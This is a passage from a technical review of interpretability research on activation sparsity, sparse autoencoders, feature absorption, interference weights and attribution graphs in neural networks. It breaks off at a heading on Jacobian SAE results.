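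Li and colleagues tested whether the sparsity comes from the data, since each photograph contains only a few of the things that photographs can contain. They trained ViT on images with random labels, and then on images made of random pixels. In both cases, every layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. In a third test, the network never saw the same random image twice, so it had nothing to memorise. Some middle layers then had 10% to 20% of their neurons active, which is still far below 50%.

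Li and colleagues therefore suspect that training causes the sparsity. Suppose the last layer computes f = Va from the activations a, its weights V are random with mean zero, and the loss is ½‖f − y‖² for a target y. The derivative of the loss with respect to one activation aᵢ is vᵢ · (Va − y), where vᵢ is the column of V that multiplies aᵢ. Averaged over random V, every term is zero except aᵢ‖vᵢ‖², which is positive whenever the neuron is active. The first step of training therefore tends to reduce the activations of active neurons, whatever the data, because their contributions are still only noise that adds to the error. This argument covers only the first step, after which V is no longer independent of the targets.

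Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, look for an explanation that covers deep networks and the whole of training. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights at which small changes to them barely raise the loss, and the randomness in ordinary training tends to favour such settings. For one token in a ReLU layer with input x, the gradient of the loss with respect to neuron j's incoming weights is gⱼx if the neuron is active and zero if it is silent, where gⱼ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that neuron's activation. Squaring these gradients and adding them up gives

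number of active neurons = (total squared gradient) / (‖x‖² × average g² among active neurons)

The numerator, averaged over the training data, equals what Peng and colleagues call augmented flatness, which is lower when the minimum is flatter.

This formula holds for any ReLU layer at any time, including a dense one before training, so the explanation depends on how the numerator and denominator change. In a ViT trained on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, the numerator rose during training, which means the network became less flat by this measure. The activations became sparser only because the denominator rose faster, though flatness may have limited the numerator's rise.

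Peng and colleagues also tried activation functions whose flat part has a nonzero output, in a ViT modified to strengthen the effect. At least 70% of the derivatives became zero in the deeper layers, while at least 70% of the activations stayed nonzero in most layers. Training seems to favour neurons that don't respond to small changes in their input. With ReLU, such neurons also output zero.

Many activations are small enough to drop, even in models with SiLU or GELU. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* reports that this happens when nothing in the design or training encourages it. Tasou and colleagues call this "graded sparsity" because SiLU and GELU weaken small inputs instead of removing them.

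### Cheaper inference, but no meanings

T5-Base has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer and writes their output to a residual stream with 768 entries. The layer's second matrix takes 2 × 768 × 3,072 operations per token, or about 4.7 million. If only 83 neurons are active (2.7%), skipping the zeros reduces this to about 127,000. The first matrix is harder to speed up because skipping inactive neurons requires identifying them before computing their activations. Li and colleagues suggest an approximate search for the neurons whose weights best match the input.

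Actual savings have been much smaller. Li and colleagues modified the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 to keep only the 128 largest activations in each feed-forward layer, and text generation on a Google TPU chip took about 10% less time. The saving was limited because feed-forward layers are only part of the model and the chip is built for dense arithmetic. In their 2025 survey, Tasou and colleagues still describe the potential of sparsity in production systems as "largely untapped".

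These savings don't depend on what the neurons respond to. The ViT trained on random pixels also had sparse activations, though its images contained no objects for a neuron to represent. A rarely active neuron can also respond to several unrelated things, as superposition predicts. For example, if legal citations, Korean text and chess moves each make up 0.5% of tokens, a neuron that responds to all three is active on only 1.5% of tokens.

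### What a sparse autoencoder is trained to do

If an SAE with latents f rebuilds an activation vector a as â, the standard training objective, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, is to minimise

average of ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty, and a larger λ pushes more latents to zero. Many recent SAEs have no penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

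Both versions reward an accurate reconstruction from few active latents. Neither depends on how the network computed a or what later layers do with it, so one could save the activation vectors to disk, delete the network, and still train the same SAE.

An SAE can account for most of the variance in its data while missing most of the directions that produced it. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE they trained accounted for about 71% of the variance but found only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, which keeps the k largest latents for each vector, found 43%. The true directions could have reconstructed every vector perfectly with the same average number active, so the objective wasn't at fault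 here. Training had settled on a worse solution, which was hard to detect from the reconstruction score.

### Feature absorption

In other cases, the objective itself prefers the wrong features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, show that this happens when one feature always comes with another. The word "short" always starts with S, for example. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and h the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation for "snake" then contains s, and the activation for "short" contains s + h. (The direction for the word "snake" itself is left out to keep the example small.)

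| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 adds | s | s |
| Latent 2 adds | h | s + h |
| Latents on "snake" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Latents on "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly, but the second uses one latent for "short" instead of two, because latent 2 has absorbed the direction s. Latent 1 now has to stay off for "short", so its encoder uses the direction s − h, which gives 1 on "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Latent 1 still looks like a "starts with S" latent, but it unexpectedly fails to activate on "short".

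If 25% of inputs start with S and 5% are the word "short", the average L1 penalty is 0.30λ with separate features and 0.25λ with absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove that in this setting the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Their proof allows latent 2 to add a vector longer than 1. Many SAEs fix that length at 1, so latent 2 must have the value √2 on "short". This raises the two latents' total on "short" from 1 to about 1.41, which is still less than the total of 2 with separate features.

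A small SAE trained on artificial data with four features recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature occurred only together with a second, the SAE showed absorption. It showed weaker absorption even when the first feature occurred without the second 5% of the time.

The "short" example comes from a real SAE, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One of its latents is active on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. To see where the model gets the first letter from, Chanin and colleagues asked it to spell the token and ablated the latents one at a time. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent before ablating it, the ablation had little effect.

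"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds for Gemma 2 2B and others trained for the paper on small Llama and Qwen models. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at once. Making an SAE sparser can therefore make its latents less reliable. When a latent is off, the feature it is said to represent may still be present and used by the network.

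### The same scores from random networks

Researchers usually judge latents by whether they make sense to a reader. To find out how much of that comes from what a network has learned, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

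- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) left in place;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh noise for each token, so that the same word never had the same embedding twice.

For each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, a language model read passages in which the latent was active and wrote a description of it. The model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

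In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped at every layer tested, while the control stayed close to 0.5. In the smallest models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar for trained and random networks.

A random network can score well because it still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, and most words are rare. For example, one latent in the network before training was active on the word "papers", which is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues point out that random weights can preserve sparse structure in the input. If an activation vector is Dz, where z is sparse, it is a weighted sum of a few columns of D. Multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which replaces the columns of D with new directions but leaves z unchanged.

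So a high average score isn't evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned. SAEs may still find more in trained networks than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim otherwise. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some latents were active on many different words and still fitted their descriptions. In random networks, latents tended to be active on only one or a few tokens, and those with a wider spread were harder to describe. Heap and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on chess games, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

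### Features of the activations or features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in the vectors at one layer, from features of the model, which its later computations use. An SAE trained on a single layer is trained to find only the first kind, so the features it finds may not be ones the model uses.

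In the simplest example, a network takes two inputs, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve in the training data. The network treats them as unrelated. Anyone who studies its activations will find the curve, but the curve is a property of the data and plays no part in the network's computation.

A well-known example has four kinds of object: blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles. Suppose later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs two active latents to describe an object by colour and shape, but only one if it has a latent for each kind of object. Because the SAE is trained to keep few latents active, it will learn "red square" and the other three combinations, although no later layer uses them.

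Listing features separately can be sparser than listing their combinations if several features are active in each group, as Bushnaq notes in the discussion under the post. With three active in each of two groups, listing every combination takes nine active latents, while listing the features separately takes six. A well-tuned SAE would then keep the groups separate, which could also be wrong, because later layers might use the combinations. In both cases, which description is sparser depends on the data, and later layers may use the other one.

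Even a feature the network uses may not stand out in the activations. Suppose ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², and the next layer computes the one weighted sum that gives x². The activations can vary in many directions, and only the next layer's weights show which one matters. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that the search for features has to include information about how the network uses its activations, such as gradients, activations from several layers, or the weights themselves. The work by Bushnaq and colleagues on splitting up weight matrices uses the weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq don't regard their argument as decisive, which is why the title includes "may be".

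### Prediction, steering and monitoring

Several commenters on the post replied that latents can be useful without being the network's own units. Knowing that a model represents red squares is informative even if the model handles red and square separately. One can also add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on a later layer to get the effect of red. Bushnaq answered that the same defence works for raw neurons, which contain all the information but break it down differently, and that SAEs were supposed to find the right breakdown.

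In another reply, a commenter proposed changing a latent and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Unlike a description of the latent, this test depends on what the later layers do. The commenter's example was Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic turned up a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge and the model kept mentioning the bridge.

Korznikov and colleagues measured both prediction and editing for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, comparing ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. In one partly random version, the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction stayed fixed at their random starting values, so training could change only which inputs activated each latent.

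The prediction test used the single latent that best indicated a property, such as the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. In a typical comparison, the ordinary SAE and the one with fixed random directions both reached 0.70 accuracy, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With more than 70,000 latents, some will match almost any property by chance, so accurate prediction from one latent is weak evidence that the SAE has found the right directions.

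The editing test copies some of the latents for "Tokyo" into the activations for "Paris". A successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs with fixed random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62. In a third version, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. This version did as well as the ordinary SAEs or better.

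Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that editing scores can't distinguish learned features from random ones seems too strong. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, so the third version could still learn a lot. Editing was clearly worse when the directions were truly random, so the ordinary SAE had learned something about directions that matter in the model, though the test also contributes to the score by training a filter to choose which latents to copy.

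A successful edit doesn't show that a latent's description is right. Ablating the "short" latent in Gemma disrupts the model's spelling, but the effect comes from the "starts with S" direction, which a description based on the word "short" would leave out.

Gaps in what a latent detects matter most when it is used for monitoring. Chanin and colleagues warn that a latent for deceptive behaviour might stay inactive in some of the cases it appears to cover. In their first-letter tests, no SAE latent did as well as a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations with labelled examples. Where such examples exist, a probe is probably the better monitor. But an SAE needs no labels, so it can suggest properties that nobody had thought to look for.

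## If features are sparse, are the connections between them sparse?

Even if a sparse autoencoder found exactly the features a network uses, and only a few were active on each input, each feature could still affect thousands of others. In superposition, feature directions overlap, and every overlap acts as a connection.

### Virtual weights

A feature in one layer of a transformer usually affects a feature in a later layer through the residual stream, not through a single weight between them. The earlier feature adds a vector, called its write direction, to the residual stream. The later feature takes a weighted sum of the stream's entries, and the weights in that sum are its read direction. The dot product of the two directions gives the earlier feature's effect on the later one, which researchers call a virtual weight.

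If the columns of a matrix D are the write directions and the rows of a matrix R are the read directions, the product RD contains a virtual weight for every pair of write and read directions. With 32,000 features on each side and a residual stream 1,000 entries wide, R and D have 32 million entries each, but their product has about a billion.

For a small example, take three features that share a two-dimensional space, with directions 120 degrees apart. The next layer only has to copy them, and it reads along the same three directions. The cosine of 120 degrees is −½, so the virtual weights are:

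| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| To copy 2 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| To copy 3 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

Copying needs only the three weights of 1, and the other six come from the overlaps. If only feature 1 is active, the sums are (1, −½, −½), and a ReLU turns them into (1, 0, 0), which is correct. If features 1 and 2 are both active, the sums are (½, ½, −1), so both copies come out at half strength. If all three are active, the sums are all zero, so none of the features is copied.

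### One hundred features in twenty dimensions

With 100 features in a 20-dimensional space, a perfect copy would need the 100 by 100 identity matrix, which has rank 100, meaning that its outputs span 100 dimensions. But everything passes through 20 dimensions, so the matrix of virtual weights has rank 20 at most and can't be the identity.

One can also work out how far from the identity it must be. Suppose every feature has a direction of length 1 and the next layer reads along the same directions:

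- The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the matrix add up to 100.
- At most 20 eigenvalues are nonzero. The sum of their squares is smallest when all 20 equal 5, which gives 20 × 25 = 500.
- For a symmetric matrix like this one, the sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries, so the squared entries add up to at least 500.
- The diagonal accounts for 100 of that, which leaves at least 400 for the 9,900 entries off the diagonal.

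The mean squared overlap is therefore at least 400/9,900, or about 0.04, which corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.2.

This bound constrains the total interference, but not how it is spread over the pairs. With random directions, the mean squared overlap is 0.05, close to the minimum, and practically every pair overlaps. At the other extreme, the features could be divided into 20 groups of five, with a single axis for each group. Then 400 of the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the other 9,500 are 0, which meets the bound exactly. The connections are sparse, but the five features in each group are indistinguishable. An intermediate arrangement gives each of ten groups of ten features its own plane, with the ten directions evenly spaced around it. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 entries are nonzero, and every feature keeps its own direction, though neighbours in a group overlap by 0.81.

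### Why rare features lead to dense connections

With a typical overlap of 0.2, a feature with activation 1 adds about 0.2 or −0.2 to the reading of every other feature. If two features are active and the signs are random, the error in a third feature's reading is about 0.28, which is small compared with a true signal of 1. A ReLU with a slightly negative bias removes most of this error. If 50 features are active, the error is about 1.4, which is larger than the signal.

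Superposition causes little interference when features are sparse. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes it as a trade-off between extra compression and interference that a nonlinear function has to filter out. But the features still have to share directions, which creates connections between them. Activation sparsity can therefore reduce interaction sparsity, because a network can store more features in the same space when each is active less often, and more pairs of features then overlap.

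*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls the effect on the connections "weight superposition". In the paper's small trained networks, how interference was spread depended on how rare the features were. When each feature was active on 25% of inputs, features settled into pentagons, with five directions evenly spaced in a plane. The overlaps within a pentagon are 0.31 and −0.81, and pentagons at right angles don't interact. When each feature was active on only 0.1% of inputs, there was no clean geometry, but no interference weight exceeded a certain size. The rarer features thus seem to have produced many weak connections instead of a few strong ones.

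### Real weights and interference weights

Olah and colleagues present their work as an informal and very preliminary note. As in the calculation above, their first toy model has 100 features in 20 dimensions. Each feature is active 2% of the time. The model computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W maps the features x into the smaller space and Wᵀ maps them back. Training rewards the model for copying x accurately, so we know in advance which connections it needs.

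They consider two definitions of an interference weight. The first compares each virtual weight with an ideal one, which the model would have if its connections didn't have to pass through the shared space:

observed weight = ideal weight + interference

Under this definition, a single weight can be partly real and partly interference. For example, a connection that should be 1 but is 0.7 contains −0.3 of interference.

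The second definition classifies each whole weight by how ablating it changes the loss. The weight is real if the loss rises and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. The weight of 0.7 would simply be real. In the three-feature example, the −½ from feature 1 to copy 2 is interference, because without it copy 2 would be correct whenever features 1 and 2 are active together.

Training can't remove that −½ without changing other connections, because it is a product of directions that those connections also use. Researchers can remove it separately only in the expanded model, where every virtual weight is its own number.

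If real weights were always large and interference weights always small, a threshold would separate them. In the first toy model the needed weights are all of similar size, which makes the task fairly easy. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder one, which has to approximate y = ReLU(Ax + v) with 128 features in 16 dimensions. A consists of eight blocks in which about 10% of the entries are nonzero, so only about 200 of its 16,384 entries are. Those entries lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For comparison, 128 unit directions in 16 dimensions have a typical overlap of at least 0.23, so roughly a quarter of the real weights are smaller than that. In the trained model, the two kinds of weight did overlap strongly in size. (The overlap didn't survive training to convergence, so the example depends on stopping early.)

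Training the same model twice from different random starting points can also help distinguish real weights from interference weights. In the first toy model, the real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other, because which features end up overlapping depends largely on chance during training.

Some of the largest weights can connect features that are never active together. In another toy model, Olah and colleagues used two sets of 100 features, and only one set could be active on any input. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. Overlap between features that never occur together does no harm in training, so training does not keep it small.

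These connections still exist in the network, and they count under the definition of interaction sparsity over all inputs, because changing one feature would change the other. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that such connections contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Ignoring these connections may be reasonable when studying what a network has learned to do, but it is riskier when predicting its behaviour on unusual inputs. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less for alignment, though they aren't fully convinced.

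### A small language model with every connection written out

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. The model has one layer, a residual stream 256 entries wide and about 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so the paths between its parts are fixed products of matrices.

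The feed-forward layer is the exception, because its neurons are nonlinear and often respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues replaced it with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to reproduce the original layer's output from the same input with few units active. The transcoder's 4,096 units serve as features, and a correction term makes up for its errors.

The expanded model has virtual weights between tokens, features and logits, which are the scores it gives each possible next token. The input side has 5,120 entries, one for each of the 4,096 tokens in the vocabulary and 1,024 positions in the text. The model has four attention heads, which move information between positions, and each head has its own set of the weights that pass through attention.

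| Connections | Size | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to logits | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to features | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to logits through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to features through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, for attention scores | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |
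| Total | | 331.4 million |

The expansion multiplies the number of weights by more than 100 without changing what the model computes.

One of these weights can only make the model's predictions worse. To complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE in the training text, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to a logit points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The inputs and outputs here are ordinary tokens, so the weight can't be the result of the transcoder finding the wrong features.

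### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues score virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predicted probabilities change when one removes the weight. If a lists the weight's contributions to all the logits and p the model's probabilities for the next token, then

effectiveness = ½ × average of Var_p(a)

where Var_p(a) is the variance of the contributions, with each token weighted by its probability. For a weight w that leads from a source with activation s straight to the logit of token j, this becomes

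effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s² p_j (1 − p_j)

A large weight can therefore have little effect. Suppose the source is active (s = 1) and a weight of 2 connects it to a token with a probability of 20%. The weight's effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.16 = 0.32. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.001% has an effectiveness of only 0.00008, because the token remains very unlikely with or without the weight.

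Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when one ablates the weight, which is the second definition from the toy models. For a weight that leads straight to a logit,

helpfulness = average of [log(1 − p_j(1 − e^(−sw))) + (sw if j is the next token, otherwise 0)]

With a weight of 2 and a probability of 20%, the first term is −0.19. The second term is 2 when token j comes next and 0 otherwise. If token j comes next in a share q of cases, the helpfulness is 2q − 0.19, so the weight helps on average only if q is above 9.5%. "utions" never follows "IN", so q is zero and the positive weight is harmful.

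Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, and the top entries were all upper-case continuations, with "T" first and "E" second. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. For a transcoder feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights are helpful ones that promote Chinese full stops and the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But another feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, and its largest weights promote Arabic script. Ranking weights by effectiveness instead of size moves the Arabic tokens down the list, though it leaves some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

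A third feature is active on newlines in computer code. Position in the text has little effect on it, even though its largest positive weights come from positions. Positions also reach the feature through attention, and the two routes nearly cancel, leaving an almost constant input. The weights with the most effect are negative ones from spaces and other blank tokens. On those tokens, the feature needs more input from attention to switch on, so it stays off.

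### How many virtual weights the model needs

On unseen text, the model's loss is 3.38 nats per token (nats are units of the natural logarithm), compared with 8.32 for guessing uniformly. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss again.

| Share removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
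| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first worked much worse than ranking them by effectiveness. But even with the effectiveness ranking, the model was badly damaged when only 1% of the weights remained, which is about as many as the original model has parameters.

With 85% of the weights removed, the remaining 50 million are about 17 times the original parameter count. Turner and colleagues wondered whether a better way to choose which weights to keep would leave many fewer. Testing all 331 million would have taken too much compute, so they took a random sample of 7,765 and tested each on a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the sample was helpful. Many of the effects were so close to zero that their sign means little, but the share was still in the tens of percent when they counted only weights with effects statistically distinguishable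 from zero. They conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis".

More hopefully, 2.43% of the weights in the same sample account for 90% of the total helpfulness of all the helpful weights. That would be about 8 million weights in the full model, less than three times the number of original parameters. Reaching 99% would take 13.6% of the weights, or about 45 million.

The 2.43% figure is a rough estimate because it corresponds to fewer than 200 weights in the sample. It also assumes that the effects of separate weights add up, which may not be true when millions are removed together. The figure for 99% is easier to believe because it fits the removal experiment, where keeping only 15% of the weights raised the loss by 0.07 nats, or about 1.4% of the model's gain over guessing.

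If only 2.43% of possible connections were present, interactions would be sparse by the usual definition. But a person would still have to read 8 million weights to understand a model with only 2.9 million parameters.

Turner and colleagues suspect that the density comes from the choice of basis and that a better basis would make the model sparser. Suppose each of 1,000 tokens that can end a word makes each of 1,000 tokens that can begin a word more likely. Connecting these tokens directly takes a million virtual weights, all of them helpful. With one extra feature for "a word has just ended", the same rule takes only 2,000 weights, 1,000 into the feature and 1,000 out of it. Filtering out interference could not reveal this shorter description, because none of the million weights is interference.

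Their results come from a tiny model whose loss was still falling when training stopped, and some transcoder features respond to several unrelated things. A larger model or a better transcoder could give different shares. Other researchers train for sparse connections, either between the learned features or, as Gao and colleagues do, in the network's own weights.

### Graphs for a single prompt

Larger models have far more pairs of features. A transcoder with 10 million features has up to 100 trillion pairs, which is too many to test separately, and Anthropic's researchers have trained transcoders with 30 million features.

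In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid most of the problem by studying one prompt at a time. They draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the likely outputs and the parts of the model that the transcoder fails to reproduce. They hold attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values on the prompt, which makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The strength of an edge between two features is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by its weight to the later one.

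An inactive feature has no edges in such a graph, so a virtual weight between two features that are never active together can't appear, however large it is. Olah and colleagues say the main reason for studying these graphs was to avoid interference weights.

The graphs are still complex before pruning. About a hundred features are active on each token, and a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, a mild setting keeps 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, the default keeps 55 nodes with a score of 0.70, and the strictest setting listed keeps 27 nodes with a score of 0.58. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly removes edges below a threshold for models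 that also process images.

A finished graph is therefore sparse for two reasons. Few features are active, partly because the transcoder's training rewards that, and researchers then remove most of the remaining edges. If a small graph still accounts for most of the output, a few strong paths dominate on that prompt, but each feature may still have many connections.

For example, Ameisen and colleagues trace how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for Michael Jordan activate features for basketball, which promote the answer. A prompt about another player would use a different connection into the basketball features. If one of these features responds to 500 players, the graph for each prompt might show only one of its incoming connections, but it has 500 across all prompts. Sparse graphs on every prompt can add up to a dense network even if every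 connection is real rather than interference.

### Global weights

Ameisen and colleagues also examined "global weights", the virtual weights between transcoder features, to describe connections across all prompts. These weights include only the direct path through the residual stream and leave out connections through attention.

Many of the largest connections between features were hard to interpret. In an 18-layer research model, a feature that promotes the names of games had strong connections to features with no clear relation to games. To see how common this was, the researchers checked all the connections of 1,000 features on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, the top one in a million, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might still be active together in other text, so this suggests interference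 but doesn't prove it.

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a number that reflects how often its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues propose target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For a source feature with activation aᵢ, a target feature with activation aⱼ and a virtual weight Vᵢⱼ, it is

TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × (average of aᵢaⱼ) / (average of aⱼ)

If activations are only 0 or 1, the fraction is the share of the target's active tokens on which the source is also active. A weight of 2 between features that never occur together becomes 0. A weight of 0.1 becomes 0.05 if the source is active on half of the target's tokens. When the game feature's connections were ranked this way, many more of them made sense.

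TWERA removes interference, but Ameisen and colleagues found that it also gives high scores to many extremely small virtual weights because their features often occur together. The scores also depend on the text used to measure activations, which *Circuit Insights* (2025) treats as a limitation for a method that is supposed to describe the weights. If one feature inhibits another so reliably that the two are never active together, TWERA sets their connection to zero, even though it is real and important.

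Another remedy is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues used the 10,000 problems that add two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features that were active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, and most of the connections between them made sense. For instance, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 connect to features for sums that end in 5. Restricting the features didn't change the virtual weights, but it removed most of the pairs of features that are never active together.

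Some features can be interpreted even without such a restriction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) interprets SAE features from their weights alone, then checks the predicted effects by ablation. In layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, it identifies features whose weights point to a coherent set of output tokens. These features show that interference doesn't hide every connection, but they aren't a typical sample, because they had to pass three tests based on their weights.

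## How can sparse interactions be measured and trained for?

Researchers can look for sparse interactions in a network as it is, search for features with sparse connections between them, or retrain the network so that its parts interact less. Methods that can change more can produce sparser interactions, but their results are weaker evidence about the original network.

### Contributions to a single output

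A unit can be highly active and still have no effect on the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each hidden unit's activation with its contribution. In the simplest version, the contribution is the activation multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. If four units have activations (5, 4, 3, 2) and derivatives (0, 2, 0, −½), their contributions are (0, 8, 0, −1), so two of the four active units contribute nothing.

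Melander and colleagues measure sparsity with the Hoyer index, which for n values c is

(√n − Σ|c| / √(Σc²)) / (√n − 1)

The sparsity measure is 0 when all values are the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. In the example, it is 0.09 for the activations and 0.88 for the contributions.

They applied the index to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 photographs and taking the score of the top-ranked class as the output. They averaged derivatives along a path from a baseline, as Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, then summed the contributions within each channel, a group of units that apply the same filter at different places in the image. Contributions were sparser than activations at every layer examined, and became sparser in later layers. Contributions were also sparser than activations in ViT-B, a vision transformer.

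This is partly arithmetic, because a unit with zero activation contributes nothing, so there can't be more nonzero contributions than nonzero activations. But the contributions could still have been less sparse than the activations by the Hoyer index. For example, activations of (4, 1) with derivatives of (1, 4) give contributions of (4, 4), which are as dense as possible. Summing the contributions within each channel may also have made them look sparser, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, while activations after a ReLU can't. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones.

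Ablation gives better evidence that contributions identify the channels that matter. Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of channels that act together. For the class "black widow", removing the 2% of channels that ranked highest in the two best-matching groups greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, they needed to remove fewer channels when choosing them by contributions rather than activations. Contributions also had this advantage in ViT-B, though ablation worked less well there than in ResNet-50.

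The network was never trained to have sparse contributions, so this method finds sparsity that was already there. But it measures contributions to only one output per image. A channel that contributes nothing to "panda" may contribute a lot to "violin", and the full set of connections from channels to classes could still be dense.

### How Jacobian SAEs work

Farnik and colleagues also leave the network unchanged, but they train a new basis for it. A Jacobian SAE is a pair of sparse autoencoders, one on each side of a feed-forward layer, trained together with a penalty on the connections between their latents. For each token:

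1. The first SAE turns the layer's input x into latents and keeps the 32 largest.
2. The second SAE does the same with the layer's output y.
3. A combined function describes how the first set of latents determines the second. It decodes the input latents, runs the layer on the result, and encodes what comes out.
4. The Jacobian J of this function contains the derivative of every output latent with respect to every input latent.

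Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) Σ|J_ij|

where x̂ and ŷ are the reconstructions and k is the number of latents kept, here 32. If λ is zero, the result is two ordinary SAEs.

The penalty works by changing the latents, since it can't change the layer. In the earlier example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (2x₁ + x₂, x₁ + 2x₂), the Jacobian has the entries 2, 1, 1 and 2, which add up to 6. In the rotated coordinates u and v, the entries are 3, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 4. The squares add up to 10 in both cases, so the penalty is lower only because the second matrix is sparser.

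For a batch of 1,000 tokens, the full Jacobians would have about a trillion entries. Only the 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token that join active latents can be nonzero, so Farnik and colleagues compute just those, as

J = (E W₂) · diag(φ′) · (W₁ D)

where D holds the decoder directions of the active input latents, W₁ and W₂ are the layer's two weight matrices, φ′ is the slope of each hidden neuron's activation function, and E holds the encoder directions of the active output latents. Training a pair on Pythia-70m took 72 minutes, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the cost of training two.

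### Results on Pythia

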